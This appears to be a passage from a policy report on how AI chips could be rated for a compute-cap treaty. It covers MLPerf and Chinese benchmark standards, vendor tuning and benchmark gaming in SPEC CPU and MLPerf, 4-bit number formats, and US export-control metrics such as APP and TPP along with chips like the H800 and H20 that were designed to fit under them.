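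### Whose software the tests start from

The reference implementation for Llama 3.1 405B uses NeMo, Nvidia's software for training models. MLCommons explains that the task force started from NeMo's ready-made recipe for the model and tested the code on Nvidia's H100. The DeepSeek-V3 reference also runs on NeMo, according to MLCommons (2026). AMD led the work on Llama 3.1 8B, its first time in charge of an MLPerf training test, but even that test reused the code written for the 405B version.

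The gpt-oss 20B test had more balanced origins, with AMD, Nvidia and NIT University leading the task force. MLCommons reports that the reference code uses AMD's Primus, which runs on both companies' chips, and that the task force validated it mainly on AMD's MI355X and Nvidia's B200. The task force also set the quality target after trials on those two chips. A company with a third kind of chip would learn only later whether its runs reached the target as consistently.

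The reference code gives Nvidia an advantage in engineering time. A company whose software already runs the reference can start tuning at once, while others must first port the model to their own software and show that it still learns at the right rate. The speed of the reference code gives Nvidia little advantage in the published results. MLCommons' *Text Summarization using LLAMA3_1-405b* warns that reference code is usually not the fastest and advises people to run the chip vendor's version instead.

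AMD's design for Llama 3.1 8B reduced that burden. Training starts from random weights, so nobody has to convert a saved checkpoint for a different training framework, a step Arunachalam and colleagues describe as a possible hurdle. As a result, the test now times the early part of training. This matters little for a dense model such as Llama, but in gpt-oss 20B it leaves the router untrained, so a choice made to let more companies take part can make a test less representative.

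Vendors seem more likely to run the tests they helped design, though the size of the tests may explain this better than who designed them. In v5.1, AMD submitted results on Llama 3.1 8B and on fine-tuning, but not on the 405B test. In the first round that included DeepSeek-V3, Wccftech found no results from Nvidia's competitors. The smallest DeepSeek-V3 system in that comparison had 256 GPUs, whereas Llama 3.1 8B fits on one server.

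The best argument for vendor leadership is that few others could do the work. The Llama 3.1 405B checkpoint that the task force abandoned had been trained on 32 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so that run needed about 7.8 × 10²² operations. At 400 trillion operations per second, a plausible speed for an H100, this would take 54,000 chip-hours, or more than six years on one chip. A university or standards office would struggle to pay for several such attempts, and it would also need engineers who know how to train a model of this size.

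Competition between vendors also offers some protection when the competitors help choose the tests. AMD has good reason to resist a test that suits only Nvidia, but no participant has the same reason to defend Huawei's interests.

### Chinese companies in MLPerf

Chinese chips appeared in several early rounds. Alibaba entered its Hanguang 800, a chip from its T-Head unit, in the first inference round in 2019. The Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology submitted training results on Huawei's Ascend 910 in 2020. Biren, a GPU start-up in Shanghai, entered its BR104 in Inference v2.1 in 2022, and Alibaba submitted its HALO software platform in the same round. Inspur and other Chinese server makers took part regularly, mainly with Nvidia's chips.

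Their presence has since shrunk. insideHPC's list of submitters to Training v5.1 includes Lenovo, which makes servers, but no Chinese chip maker. MLCommons' list for v6.0, seven months later, does not include Lenovo, Alibaba, Biren, Cambricon or Huawei.

Membership rules are part of the reason. MLCommons limited MLPerf submissions to members when it took over the benchmarks. It then restricted companies listed by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls. Huawei, Cambricon and Biren are all on the bureau's Entity List. The late-2024 version of MLCommons' *Join Our Community* let listed companies take part only as affiliates, who could follow the work but not speak or take part in benchmarks. The newer rule limits them to "Open Initiatives", probably the groups that anyone may join, such as storage and automotive. The training and inference groups admit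 only members and affiliates.

Some companies might stay away even without the rule, because MLPerf publishes submitters' code. A Chinese company with an unexpectedly strong result might also worry about attracting tighter export controls.

Without MLPerf results, ratings have to rely on other evidence. Iluvatar CoreX, a Chinese chip maker, says its Tiangai 300 beats Nvidia's H200 on selected metrics, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). A maker that selects its own metrics can nearly always find some on which it wins. For *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis measured the arithmetic and memory performance of Huawei's Ascend 950PR themselves. Those figures are more trustworthy and would supply the two inputs for a roofline estimate, but they can't replace timing on whole tasks.

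### China's own tests

China's national AI standards come from the subcommittee SAC/TC28/SC42, whose secretariat is at the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI). SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards work, attended the subcommittee's meetings in December 2025, which drew more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) lists an "AI Computing Power Benchmark" among the priorities for both halves of the year. Yang Lei of CESI told the meeting that China had long taken chips, models and test methods from abroad, and was moving to a "closed-loop" system in which it would develop all of them at home. China already has its own driving cycle for testing cars.

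Government has a much more direct role here than in MLCommons. The subcommittee's main guiding document is the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which China's industry ministry (MIIT) issued with other government bodies. It calls for at least 50 new national and sector standards on AI by 2026.

The closest Chinese counterpart to MLPerf is a national standard for testing the performance of AI servers and clusters. SESEC's *China’s Efforts in Performance Benchmarking for AI Server Systems* reports that 16 manufacturers, including Huawei, Intel and Nvidia, helped draft it in a Chinese committee.

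The drafters thought existing benchmarks, including MLPerf, were inadequate. They complained that public models and datasets reveal little about servers used in particular industries, such as finance. This is a fair point, but if every industry tests its own models, chips can no longer all be compared on one scale. The drafters also complained that benchmarks time only steady running, not the conditions in which a system really operates. MLPerf Training is open to that criticism because its runs are very short.

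The same text exists in three forms. It began as CESA 1169, an association standard, which industry groups can issue faster than the state can issue national ones. SESEC dates this version to 2019, but it is probably later because its number is higher than those of related standards from 2020. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international engineering body based in the United States, published its version as IEEE 2937 on 14 September 2022, according to AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Performance Benchmarking for Artificial Intelligence Server Systems*. The national version was under review in mid-2024 and was published as GB/T 45087-2024. SESEC describes the project as a trial of developing a standard in China and internationally at the same time.

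According to the abstract reproduced by StandICT.eu, IEEE 2937 covers test methods, metrics and requirements for benchmarking tools, for both general models and models used in specific fields. A standard for methods goes out of date more slowly than a list of models. But two laboratories could follow it with different models and produce ratings that can't be compared, so a rating system would still need an agreed list of models.

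AISBench fills part of that gap. The name refers to both a working group under the subcommittee and a testing tool. In June 2024, 24 companies agreed at an AISBench workshop to develop the standard further and improve the group's tools. AISBench's documentation covers multi-turn dialogue, synthetic datasets, users' own datasets and control of the request rate. It also covers steady-state testing, which the drafters found too narrow in other benchmarks.

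The tool's 2025 roadmap suggests that it is keeping up with changes in AI workloads. AISBench marked speed tests on multi-turn dialogue as complete in August 2025, when every language test for data centres in MLPerf Inference still used separate requests. It also planned tests of search and coding agents for September and tests of models that handle several kinds of media for November. But adding a dataset to a flexible tool takes far less work than preparing an MLPerf test.

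Several other Chinese or international efforts cover parts of the same ground:

| Test or standard | Issuing body | What it covers | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45087 | China's national AI subcommittee | Servers and clusters, on general and industry-specific models | 2024 |
| IEEE 2937 | IEEE, from a Chinese project | Test methods, metrics and tools for AI servers and clusters | 2022 |
| AISBench tool | Working group under the subcommittee | Language model services, with agents and multimodal models planned | Roadmap to November 2025 |
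| T/CESA 1119, 1120 and 1121 | Chinese association standards | Deep-learning chips in the cloud, at the edge and in devices | 2020 |
| ITU-T F.748.11 | The UN's telecommunications agency | Metrics and methods for benchmarking neural-network processors | 2020 |

The three association standards come from the subcommittee's chip and system group, according to SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Chip and System Research Working Group*. The standards divide chips by where they are used, which avoids comparing a data-centre chip with one in a phone. But standards from 2020 predate reasoning models and agents, so any models they specify would need replacing.

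FlagPerf, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), is open-source software that times chips from several Chinese makers and Nvidia on single operations and on models such as ResNet-50 and BERT. MLPerf has dropped both models from its training suite. BenchCouncil, a largely academic organisation, has published suites under the name AIBench and started a group on standards for large language models. In BenchCouncil's *Meeting Minutes of the First Work Group Meeting*, its researcher Jianfeng Zhan opens by introducing "evaluatology", a proposed science of evaluation, which suggests that the group is interested in theory as well as ranking chips.

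China has many tests but no obvious equivalent of MLPerf's public rounds, in which rivals run the same fixed models by the same deadline and check each other's code. SESEC reports that China's chip groups are concentrating on guidance documents to help different AI chips work together, because the chips are still immature and changing fast.

### Shared models, separate institutions

MLCommons and China's standards bodies have far more overlap in their models than in their memberships. Two of the seven tests in MLPerf Training v6.1 use Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3.5 397B, which are the two largest language models in the suite. Inference v6.0 used DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-VL and Wan 2.2, and MLPerf Endpoints includes DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models. Chinese companies publish many of the best models that submitters can download. A developer can influence MLPerf by publishing a model under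 a permissive licence, without attending a meeting.

Tests with similar names can load a chip very differently. A worked example in AISBench's documentation tests the mathematical ability of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small dense model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. MLPerf Inference uses the full DeepSeek-R1, which does about 2.6 times as much arithmetic per token but has 48 times as many parameters to hold in memory. The full model has to be spread over several chips. The small one takes up 14 gigabytes in 8-bit form and fits on one chip, so a speed test on it would put no load on the links between chips. If a treaty named only "DeepSeek-R1" as a reference workload, each side could choose the version that gave its own chips the lower rating.

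Chinese models also favor some chips over others. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released versions of several of its software libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Shan and Patel expect it to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027. If DeepSeek designs its next models to run well on Ascends, Huawei's chips will rate higher on a test based on those models than on one based on models designed for Nvidia's chips. A cap would then allow China fewer Ascends.

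## Tuning to a published test: SPEC CPU and MLPerf

A vendor that knows the reference workload can raise its chip's rating by writing better software for that workload. SPEC has dealt with this problem in its SPEC CPU suites, which have tested ordinary processors since 1989. Each suite is a set of programs that SPEC distributes as source code. Testers use a compiler to translate the programs into machine instructions, so a better compiler can raise the score of an unchanged processor. Several processor makers write their own compilers.

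### General tuning, narrow tuning and test recognition

General tuning speeds up many programs, including ones that have little in common with the test, but it can still help a test more than the real program the test is based on. For example, *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)* (2026) shows that version 22 of the LLVM compiler recognises a roundabout way of multiplying 64-bit numbers and replaces it with a single instruction. Any program that multiplies this way can gain, including the version of Stockfish, a chess program, in SPEC's newest suite. The ordinary Stockfish gains nothing, because it already multiplies efficiently through a language extension that SPEC disabled.

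Narrow tuning helps only programs that closely resemble the test. SPEC's first suite included matrix300, which only multiplied matrices. *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks* gives figures showing that an improved compiler made matrix300 more than nine times as fast but had almost no effect on eight of the suite's ten programs.

Test recognition means that software identifies a test and treats it specially, as Volkswagen's engine software did with emissions tests. In 2026 Intel released the Binary Optimization Tool, which rewrites finished programs to run faster on some of its newest processors. It supports only a short list of programs, including Geekbench 6, a popular processor test. Primate Labs' *Geekbench 6 and Intel's Binary Optimization Tool* (2026) reports gains of up to 40% on individual tests and 8% overall. According to TweakTown's *Intel's iBOT does more than code rearrangement*,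 the tool identifies programs by checksum, a number calculated from a file's contents.

The speedup was ordinary engineering. Tom's Hardware's *Geekbench investigates up to 30% jump with Intel's iBOT* reports that, on one image-processing test, the tool increased the use of vector instructions, which handle several numbers at once, almost fifteen-fold. Intel left the tool off by default and told reviewers about it. But the scores are misleading because programs that aren't on Intel's list get none of the benefit. Primate Labs at first couldn't tell which results came from the tool, so it put a warning on every result from a processor that could run it.

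General tuning does little harm to a rating, because the test and the real work speed up together. Narrow tuning speeds up the test more than the work, and test recognition may not speed up the work at all. AI may blur these distinctions by making specialised code easier to write. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu considers it plausible that developers will within some years write specialised versions of programs as large as databases. If ordinary users had code tuned to their own programs, a narrowly tuned test would be a better guide to the performance they would get from a chip than it is now.

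### matrix300, libquantum and xalancbmk

Blocking is the technique that broke matrix300. Multiplying matrices uses each number many times. A simple program works through whole rows and columns, so by the time it reuses a number, that number has often dropped out of the cache, the small, fast memory on the processor. Blocking divides the matrices into pieces that fit in the cache and finishes the work on each piece before moving on. In roofline terms, it raises the number of operations per byte. SPEC had included matrix300 to exercise the memory system, but with blocking the program put little load on it.

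Matrix300 was easy to tune for because it spent 99% of its running time in one line of code. With the improved compiler, an IBM workstation ran it 730 times as fast as SPEC's reference machine, while the other programs ran between about 30 and 140 times as fast. SPEC combined its ten tests with a geometric mean, so a ninefold gain on one test raised the overall score by about 25%.

In *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released*, Case called blocking legitimate and useful, and objected only that matrix300 gave it too much weight. The test's input data were also constants in the program text, so an aggressive compiler could do most of the calculation before the program ran. SPEC dropped matrix300 from the 1992 suite and moved all input data to separate files.

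The new suite changed how machines compared. IBM's POWERstation 560 scored 40% lower in floating-point work (arithmetic on fractions, common in science) than it had on the old suite. Sun's SPARCstation 2 scored only 17% lower, so the IBM machine's score fell 28% relative to the Sun's. SPEC also added nine floating-point programs in 1992, so dropping matrix300 explains only part of the shift. Many vendors kept quoting the old scores, which were usually higher.

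Something similar happened to libquantum, a quantum computer simulator in the CPU2006 suite. *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts* (2024) finds that its scores varied more than other tests' scores and depended more on the number of processor cores. Its inner loop was open to optimisation, and machines with very high libquantum scores weren't necessarily among the best overall. SPEC left it out of CPU2017. Libquantum was one of twelve integer tests, so a tenfold gain on it alone would have raised the overall integer score by 21%.

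In February 2024, SPEC acted against a compiler optimisation instead of dropping a test. Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that SPEC added a note about Intel's compiler to more than 2,600 CPU2017 results, including one from June 2023 (SPEC, 2023). The compiler had used advance knowledge of the code and data of xalancbmk, a test that converts XML documents, to perform what SPEC called "a transformation that has narrow applicability". SPEC gave no figure for the gain. It stopped publishing results that used the optimisation but kept the old ones in its database for historical reference.

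SPEC needed only to publish a note, because its readers can discount a doubtful score. If a treaty had relied on those scores, its parties would have had to rate the chips again and recount every fleet that contained them.

### SPEC's rule and its limits

SPEC bans "benchmark specials", which it defines in the rules for its newest suite as methods tuned so artificially or narrowly to a SPEC test that they don't reasonably apply to independently written, real programs. A method breaks the rule if it recognises a test by its name or file path, if the compiler contains parts of the test, or if the method depends on information that could only have come from the test.

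A vendor can defend a method by showing that it speeds up part of at least one independent, real program by more than 1.75%, based on the median of ten runs with the method and the median of ten without it. If the evidence is mixed or inconclusive, the SPEC committee considers softer evidence, such as whether an open-source compiler has adopted the method.

A method that meets the 1.75% threshold has some use outside the test, but the test may not fairly represent that use. A method could qualify by making the test nine times as fast and one other program only 2% faster. Blocking helps many scientific programs and would pass easily, so today's rule would not have protected matrix300 from it. The rule works best against test recognition. To counter narrow tuning, SPEC has to rely more on choosing tests that are hard to exploit and replacing those that fail.

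Enforcement also depends on trust, because SPEC has no independent auditor and assumes in its rules that testers are honest. Other vendors review results before SPEC publishes them, but a vendor may publish a result elsewhere without review.

### How SPEC chose the tests for CPU 2026

SPEC (2026) released the successor to CPU2017 on 5 May 2026, almost nine years after CPU2017 came out. The committee considered more than 70 applications and chose 38, which it turned into 52 tests. From February 2020 to March 2023, SPEC publicly invited proposals from open-source developers, academics and companies. This search produced 33 candidates. SPEC managed to adapt 29 of them, and 24 reached the final suite.

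*SPEC CPU* (Madhav, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the committee tried to make tuning harder. It avoided programs that, like matrix300, spend most of their time in a few functions. It often excluded candidates that seemed already tuned for one member's processors. Many tests now run the same program on several different inputs, so a trick that works on only one input helps less.

The committee also counted on having more tests, because each then has less influence on the score. But with a geometric mean, adding tests dilutes a large gain only slowly. In a suite of 14 tests, a ninefold gain on one still raises the score by 17%.

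A harmless example appeared within days of the release. ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers* compares LLVM 20 with LLVM 22 on three systems. Most integer tests barely changed, but sealcrypto, which searches encrypted data, became much faster. The last column shows how much the suite's score would have risen if only sealcrypto had improved.

| System | Gain on sealcrypto | Gain on the 14-test integer suite | Gain from sealcrypto alone |
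|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Core Ultra 9 285HX | 63% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 90% | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 129% | 6.5% | 6.1% |

Nearly all the improvement came from one of the 14 tests, Sealcrypto, so a typical program would gain almost nothing from the new compiler. ServeTheHome could not identify the cause, but LLVM's multiplication shortcut may contribute, since Sealcrypto does a lot of integer arithmetic.

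SPEC also considered llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary processors, but left it out. The program relies on code written by hand for each kind of processor, which SPEC had to remove because everyone must run the same portable source. Without that code, it spent 95% of its time in a single inefficient loop and was limited by arithmetic much more than it is in real use.

AI accelerators differ from one another far more than ordinary processors do, and no single portable program would run well on all of them. MLPerf therefore lets vendors rewrite the reference code for their own chips, which leaves much more room for tuning than SPEC does.

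### A 2.77-fold gain without new hardware

NVIDIA compared the results of its GB300 systems in MLPerf Inference v5.1 (September 2025) and v6.0 (April 2026), measured in tokens per second per GPU.

| Test | v5.1 | v6.0 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77-fold |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68-fold |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52-fold |
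| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21-fold |

For DeepSeek-R1, Nvidia credits two improvements. Its engineers wrote faster kernels, the small programs that carry out each step on the chip, and merged some of them. Merging kernels can save the chip from writing an intermediate result to memory and reading it back. The engineers also spread the attention computation more evenly across GPUs, so fewer had to wait for others. Nvidia does not say how much each change contributed.

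Meeting the server scenario's time limits cut the system's throughput by half from its offline level in v5.1, but by only 18% in v6.0. Faster kernels help in both scenarios, but balancing matters more when nearly every user must get a prompt answer, because one overloaded GPU can make many requests late. Balancing may account for much of the difference between 1.68 and 2.77.

Nvidia used four other techniques for the new interactive scenario. That scenario had no earlier result for comparison, so these techniques can't explain the 2.77-fold gain. The first runs prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs. When the same GPU does both, a long new prompt can delay the next token for other users. Separate groups prevent this delay and let engineers configure each group for its own work. The second estimates how much computation a request would need on different groups of GPUs before choosing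 where to send it. Nvidia also split the model's experts across many GPUs and predicted several tokens at once, as described above.

Most of this tuning is useful outside the test. Nvidia's serving software is open source, and companies that run DeepSeek-R1 on GB300s can use the improvements. But Llama gained much less over the same six months, so some of the work must have suited DeepSeek-R1 in particular. These results don't show how much a company running a third model would gain.

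### Four-bit numbers and the accuracy floor

A vendor can also speed up a model by storing its numbers in fewer bits. The two main 4-bit formats are MXFP4, an industry standard, and NVFP4, which Nvidia designed. In both, four bits can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, positive or negative. Both formats therefore divide the numbers into small blocks, and the chip multiplies every value in a block by a scale stored for that block.

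| | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per block | 32 | 16 |
| Scale | 8 bits, powers of two only | 8 bits, finer steps |
| Average storage per number | 4.25 bits | 4.5 bits |

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.9. NVFP4 can use a scale very close to 0.15, and 6 × 0.15 gives 0.9. MXFP4 must use either 1/8, which reaches only 0.75, or 1/4, which rounds 0.9 up to 1. NVFP4's finer scales and smaller blocks usually make it more accurate, but it takes up slightly more memory. It also has a scale for each whole table of numbers.

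Storing weights in fewer bits reduces memory traffic, which can change which chip leads. The invented chip A took 47 milliseconds to read the 16-bit weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, so it missed a limit of 40 milliseconds per token that chip B could meet. NVFP4 shrinks the weights from 140 gigabytes to about 39, so chip A can read them in 13 milliseconds. It then meets the limit and produces more than three times as many tokens as chip B.

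Chip A could do this even if it had to convert the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying. To speed up the arithmetic as well, a chip needs circuits that multiply 4-bit numbers directly. These are smaller than 8-bit circuits, so designers can fit more of them on a chip. Nvidia's H100 has none, but the company added them in its next generation, Blackwell, where they run at twice the 8-bit speed. For the GB300, it raised 4-bit performance by half and left 8-bit performance about the same. Chip makers adapt their hardware when it is profitable, including to fit legal thresholds, and a test that allows 4-bit arithmetic gives them another reason to build these circuits.

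MLPerf Inference usually requires a 4-bit version of a model to reach at least 99% of the reference model's accuracy. If the reference model answers 80% of the questions correctly, the 4-bit version must reach 79.2%. Some tests have also had a stricter version at 99.9%, which requires 79.92%. A vendor that falls short can keep the most sensitive parts of the model in 8 or 16 bits. MLPerf also requires submitters to explain in advance how they convert the weights.

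The floor covers only the test's own questions. A 4-bit model might pass on short mathematics problems but do worse in a less common language or over a long agent session. If its operator then went back to 8 bits, the chip's rating would be based on arithmetic the operator doesn't use. On a compute-bound test, allowing 4-bit arithmetic instead of requiring 8-bit could as much as double a Blackwell chip's rating. A treaty would therefore have to name the permitted formats and provide for checks on which ones laboratories use.

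### What MLPerf's rules catch

MLCommons has more defences than SPEC, partly because it gives vendors more freedom.

| Defence | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Closed division, in which everyone runs the same model | A switch to a smaller or easier model | Software tuned for that one model |
| Accuracy floor or quality target | Shortcuts that spoil the answers | Damage that appears only on other questions |
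| Ban on detecting the benchmark | Special code that runs only during the test | Tuned code that runs all the time |
| Compliance tests | Skipped work, stored answers, tuning to one order of requests | Tuning to the fixed model and questions |
| Limits on training settings | A win through a costly search for better settings | Better kernels |
| Source code disclosure | Rule-breaking that reviewers can see in the code | Tricks in closed libraries, drivers or the chip itself |
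| Audit | False logs, or a system that differs from its description | Results that nobody selects for audit, and anything the rules allow |

The ban on detecting the benchmark is hard to apply because serving software normally checks which model it is running and picks kernels to match. A reviewer who finds special code for DeepSeek-R1 has to decide whether it helps everyone who runs that model or only improves the test result.

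Compliance tests help because they check a system's behaviour instead of its code. Reddi and colleagues described three. One compares answers from the timed run with those from the accuracy run to detect whether the system skips work when only speed counts. Another repeats some requests to see whether the system has stored the answers. A third changes the random seed, which determines the order of requests. MLPerf also releases the official seeds only a week before submissions are due, which leaves little time to tune for a particular order.

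None of these checks would expose a compiler or kernel built around the test's fixed questions, which was the problem with xalancbmk. Fresh questions would be a better check, provided they put the same load on the chip.

MLPerf also restricts which training settings submitters may change, because better settings can shorten the time to train even when the chip is no faster. A better learning rate, for example, can let a model reach its target in fewer steps. Submitters may borrow better settings from their rivals during the review, but they have to declare what they will borrow by the Monday of the third week and submit their final code by that Wednesday. Companies with a full test system ready are best placed to use this rule.

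Submitters must disclose their own code, but third-party libraries may stay closed, as Nvidia's basic mathematics libraries are. A reviewer can see that a program calls such a library but not how the library works. Submitters must also keep complete accuracy logs in case reviewers ask for them.

All these defences guard against scores that are too high. A state under a cap would want low scores, and MLPerf has no rule against poorly optimised submissions. A submitter could run the slow reference code unchanged, pass every check in the table and earn a very low rating.

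### Software dates and whose effort counts

The gain on DeepSeek-R1 shows how much a rating can depend on its date. Suppose another chip matched a GB300's speed in the server scenario in September 2025, but its software did not improve after that. By April 2026 it would count as 0.36 of a GB300, and a cap of 100,000 GB300s would allow 277,000 of these chips. If a state bought that many and the chip's software later caught up, its fleet would have almost three times the permitted performance. Averaging over several tests would reduce the effect. With seven equally weighted tests and this gain on only one, the GB300's combined rating would rise by 16%.

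A rating therefore needs a stated software date for both the chip and the reference chip. A common date makes clear what the parties are comparing, though it does not make the comparison fair if one chip has had years of tuning and the other has just come out. The parties could then agree to retest both chips at set intervals.

They would also need a policy on whose tuning effort counts. SPEC publishes two kinds of score. For a base score, the tester compiles all the programs in a suite with the same options, as a user with little time might. For an optional peak score, the tester may choose different options for each program. In both cases, the software must be available to customers. With CPU 2026, SPEC also began to distinguish results that use a vendor's compiler from those that use an open-source one.

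A treaty rating that resembled a base score would measure the performance an ordinary buyer gets. It would probably understate the capacity of the laboratories that matter most, because they employ engineers who write their own kernels. A rating that resembled a peak score would come closer, but only if the tester wanted a high score. One solution is to use the fastest valid result that anyone has achieved on the chip by the stated date, so that an owner could not lower the rating by submitting slow software. This rule would work well for Nvidia's chips, which many companies tune and test, but less well for a chip that only its maker and a few domestic customers know how to program.

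## Export-control thresholds and the chips designed to fit them

A treaty could avoid these disputes about software by rating chips on their specifications alone. The United States has set export limits for computers that way since 1991. Tuning software doesn't change a chip's specifications, but chip makers can redesign the hardware to fit the limit.

### From CTP to APP

From August 1991 to April 2006, US export rules rated computers by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second. By the end, CTP no longer ranked machines correctly. Makers of cheap processors had added multimedia instructions that work on short numbers, and CTP counted those operations. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), this overstated the scientific capability of such machines by up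 to a factor of two. CTP also underrated vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers and which the government considered more important for national security. CTP had also become difficult to calculate. According to the bureau's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), the calculation sometimes required trade secrets about a computer's design, and experts disagreed about the answer even with that information.

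The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only arithmetic on 64-bit floating-point numbers:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + …

The formula multiplies a processor's peak speed (R), in trillions of operations per second, by a weight (W) of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). In the guide's examples, a Cray vector processor has about 3.5 times the peak speed of an AMD Opteron core, but its weighted result is more than ten times as high.

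The weights came from benchmarks and roughly reflect the share of peak speed that each kind of machine reached on programs the government cared about. APP was therefore a formula based on specifications, with a one-time correction from measured workloads. Since 1999, people had also proposed including memory bandwidth or the speed of the links between processors. The bureau rejected these measures because they were hard to define or required even more confidential data from vendors.

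APP also depends oddly on the network that connects a cluster. If the network is a standard one such as Ethernet, only the fastest single node counts. By the guide's figures, 1,024 Opteron cores on Cray's own network rate 1.6 WT, more than twice the new limit of 0.75. The same number of equally fast cores in four-core servers on Ethernet would rate 0.006 WT, 256 times less. The government made this exception because it could hardly control machines that anyone could assemble from ordinary parts, and Chinese clusters of that kind were already among the world's 500 fastest computers. A treaty based on counting computing power could not make the same exception.

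A committee of industry and government experts devised the formula, and the United States and Japan proposed it to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls on arms and on civilian goods with military uses. The members accepted it unanimously in December 2005. The US president then had to report to Congress 60 days before changing the limit. The new rule took effect in April 2006, a year after the United States had proposed the 0.75 WT limit.

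The bureau also had to convert some older limits that the other states had not discussed. For each one, it found a processor whose CTP matched the old limit, calculated that processor's APP and rounded up. It used an Intel 386, for instance, to convert a limit of 6 million operations per second to 0.00001 WT. Basing a conversion on a single processor is unreliable, especially when the new scale was introduced because it ranks machines differently. A vector processor with the same CTP could have produced a very different limit.

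Regulators have kept the formula but raised the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) put one agreed increase into US law, after another report to Congress. A comment on the first AI chip rule gives the limit as 29 WT, soon to be 70 WT. Even 29 WT is 39 times the original limit.

### October 2022: the A800 and H800

APP gives a rating of zero to any computer that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic. AI chips get most of their speed from arithmetic on 16-bit or shorter numbers, which the 2006 reform had stopped counting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) therefore introduced a separate metric for AI chips, which multiplies peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of the numbers in bits. A chip reaches the threshold of 4,800 with 300 trillion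 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones. Nvidia's A100, which Patel and Singh list at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, scores 4,992, which is 4% above the threshold.

A chip needed a licence for China only if it could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, not counting traffic to and from ordinary working memory. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the peak performance of the A100 and H100 but had links of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600 and 900. The slower links exempted both chips however fast they calculated, even though the H800 scored about 15,800, more than three times the performance threshold.

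The H800's slower links matter when many chips train one model, but good software can hide much of the delay. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s with code that moved data between chips while they were calculating. The slower links don't affect tasks that fit on one chip.

### October 2023: performance density and the H20

A year later the bureau concluded that chips below its thresholds could train AI models nearly as well as the ones it controlled. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the condition on links from the main control, although a reply to one comment in the same document states that the bureau kept it. The rule also gave the performance metric a new name and a tighter definition:

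Total Processing Performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula's factor of 2 reflects that each step counts as two operations. If a chip handles several number formats, the highest result counts. Commenters had complained that the 2022 rule did not define an "operation", and the bureau agreed. The old text had also set the bit length by the longest input or output. Many AI chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, so a literal reading would have doubled their scores. The new text considers only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied.

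The other new measure was performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have combined many small chips, each below the TPP threshold. For data-centre chips bound for China, the rule worked like this:

| | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence needed | 4,800 or more | any |
| Licence needed | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
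| Advance notice to the bureau | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Advance notice to the bureau | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | about 2.9 |

The A800 and H800 now needed licences. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, needed neither a licence nor advance notice. Its TPP is 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold. The density figure assumes that the H20 is, as is generally believed, an H100 with many circuits switched off. Its area would then be the same 814 square millimetres, because switched-off circuits still count. With the same TPP, the H20 would have required advance notice at 740 square millimetres or less, and a licence at 400 or less. The density measure was meant to catch small, efficient chips, but it also gave Nvidia a reason to sell a large chip with many circuits switched off.

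### The H20 against the H100

Nvidia greatly reduced the H20's arithmetic speed but gave it faster and larger memory than the H100 has, because the rule did not limit memory. The last column shows how many H20s a treaty would allow if it counted only that feature.

| | H100 | H20 | H20 relative to H100 | H20s allowed under a cap of 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 669,000 |
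| Link speed (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 900 | 1.00 | 100,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 | 1.19 | 84,000 |
| Memory capacity (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 | 1.20 | 83,000 |

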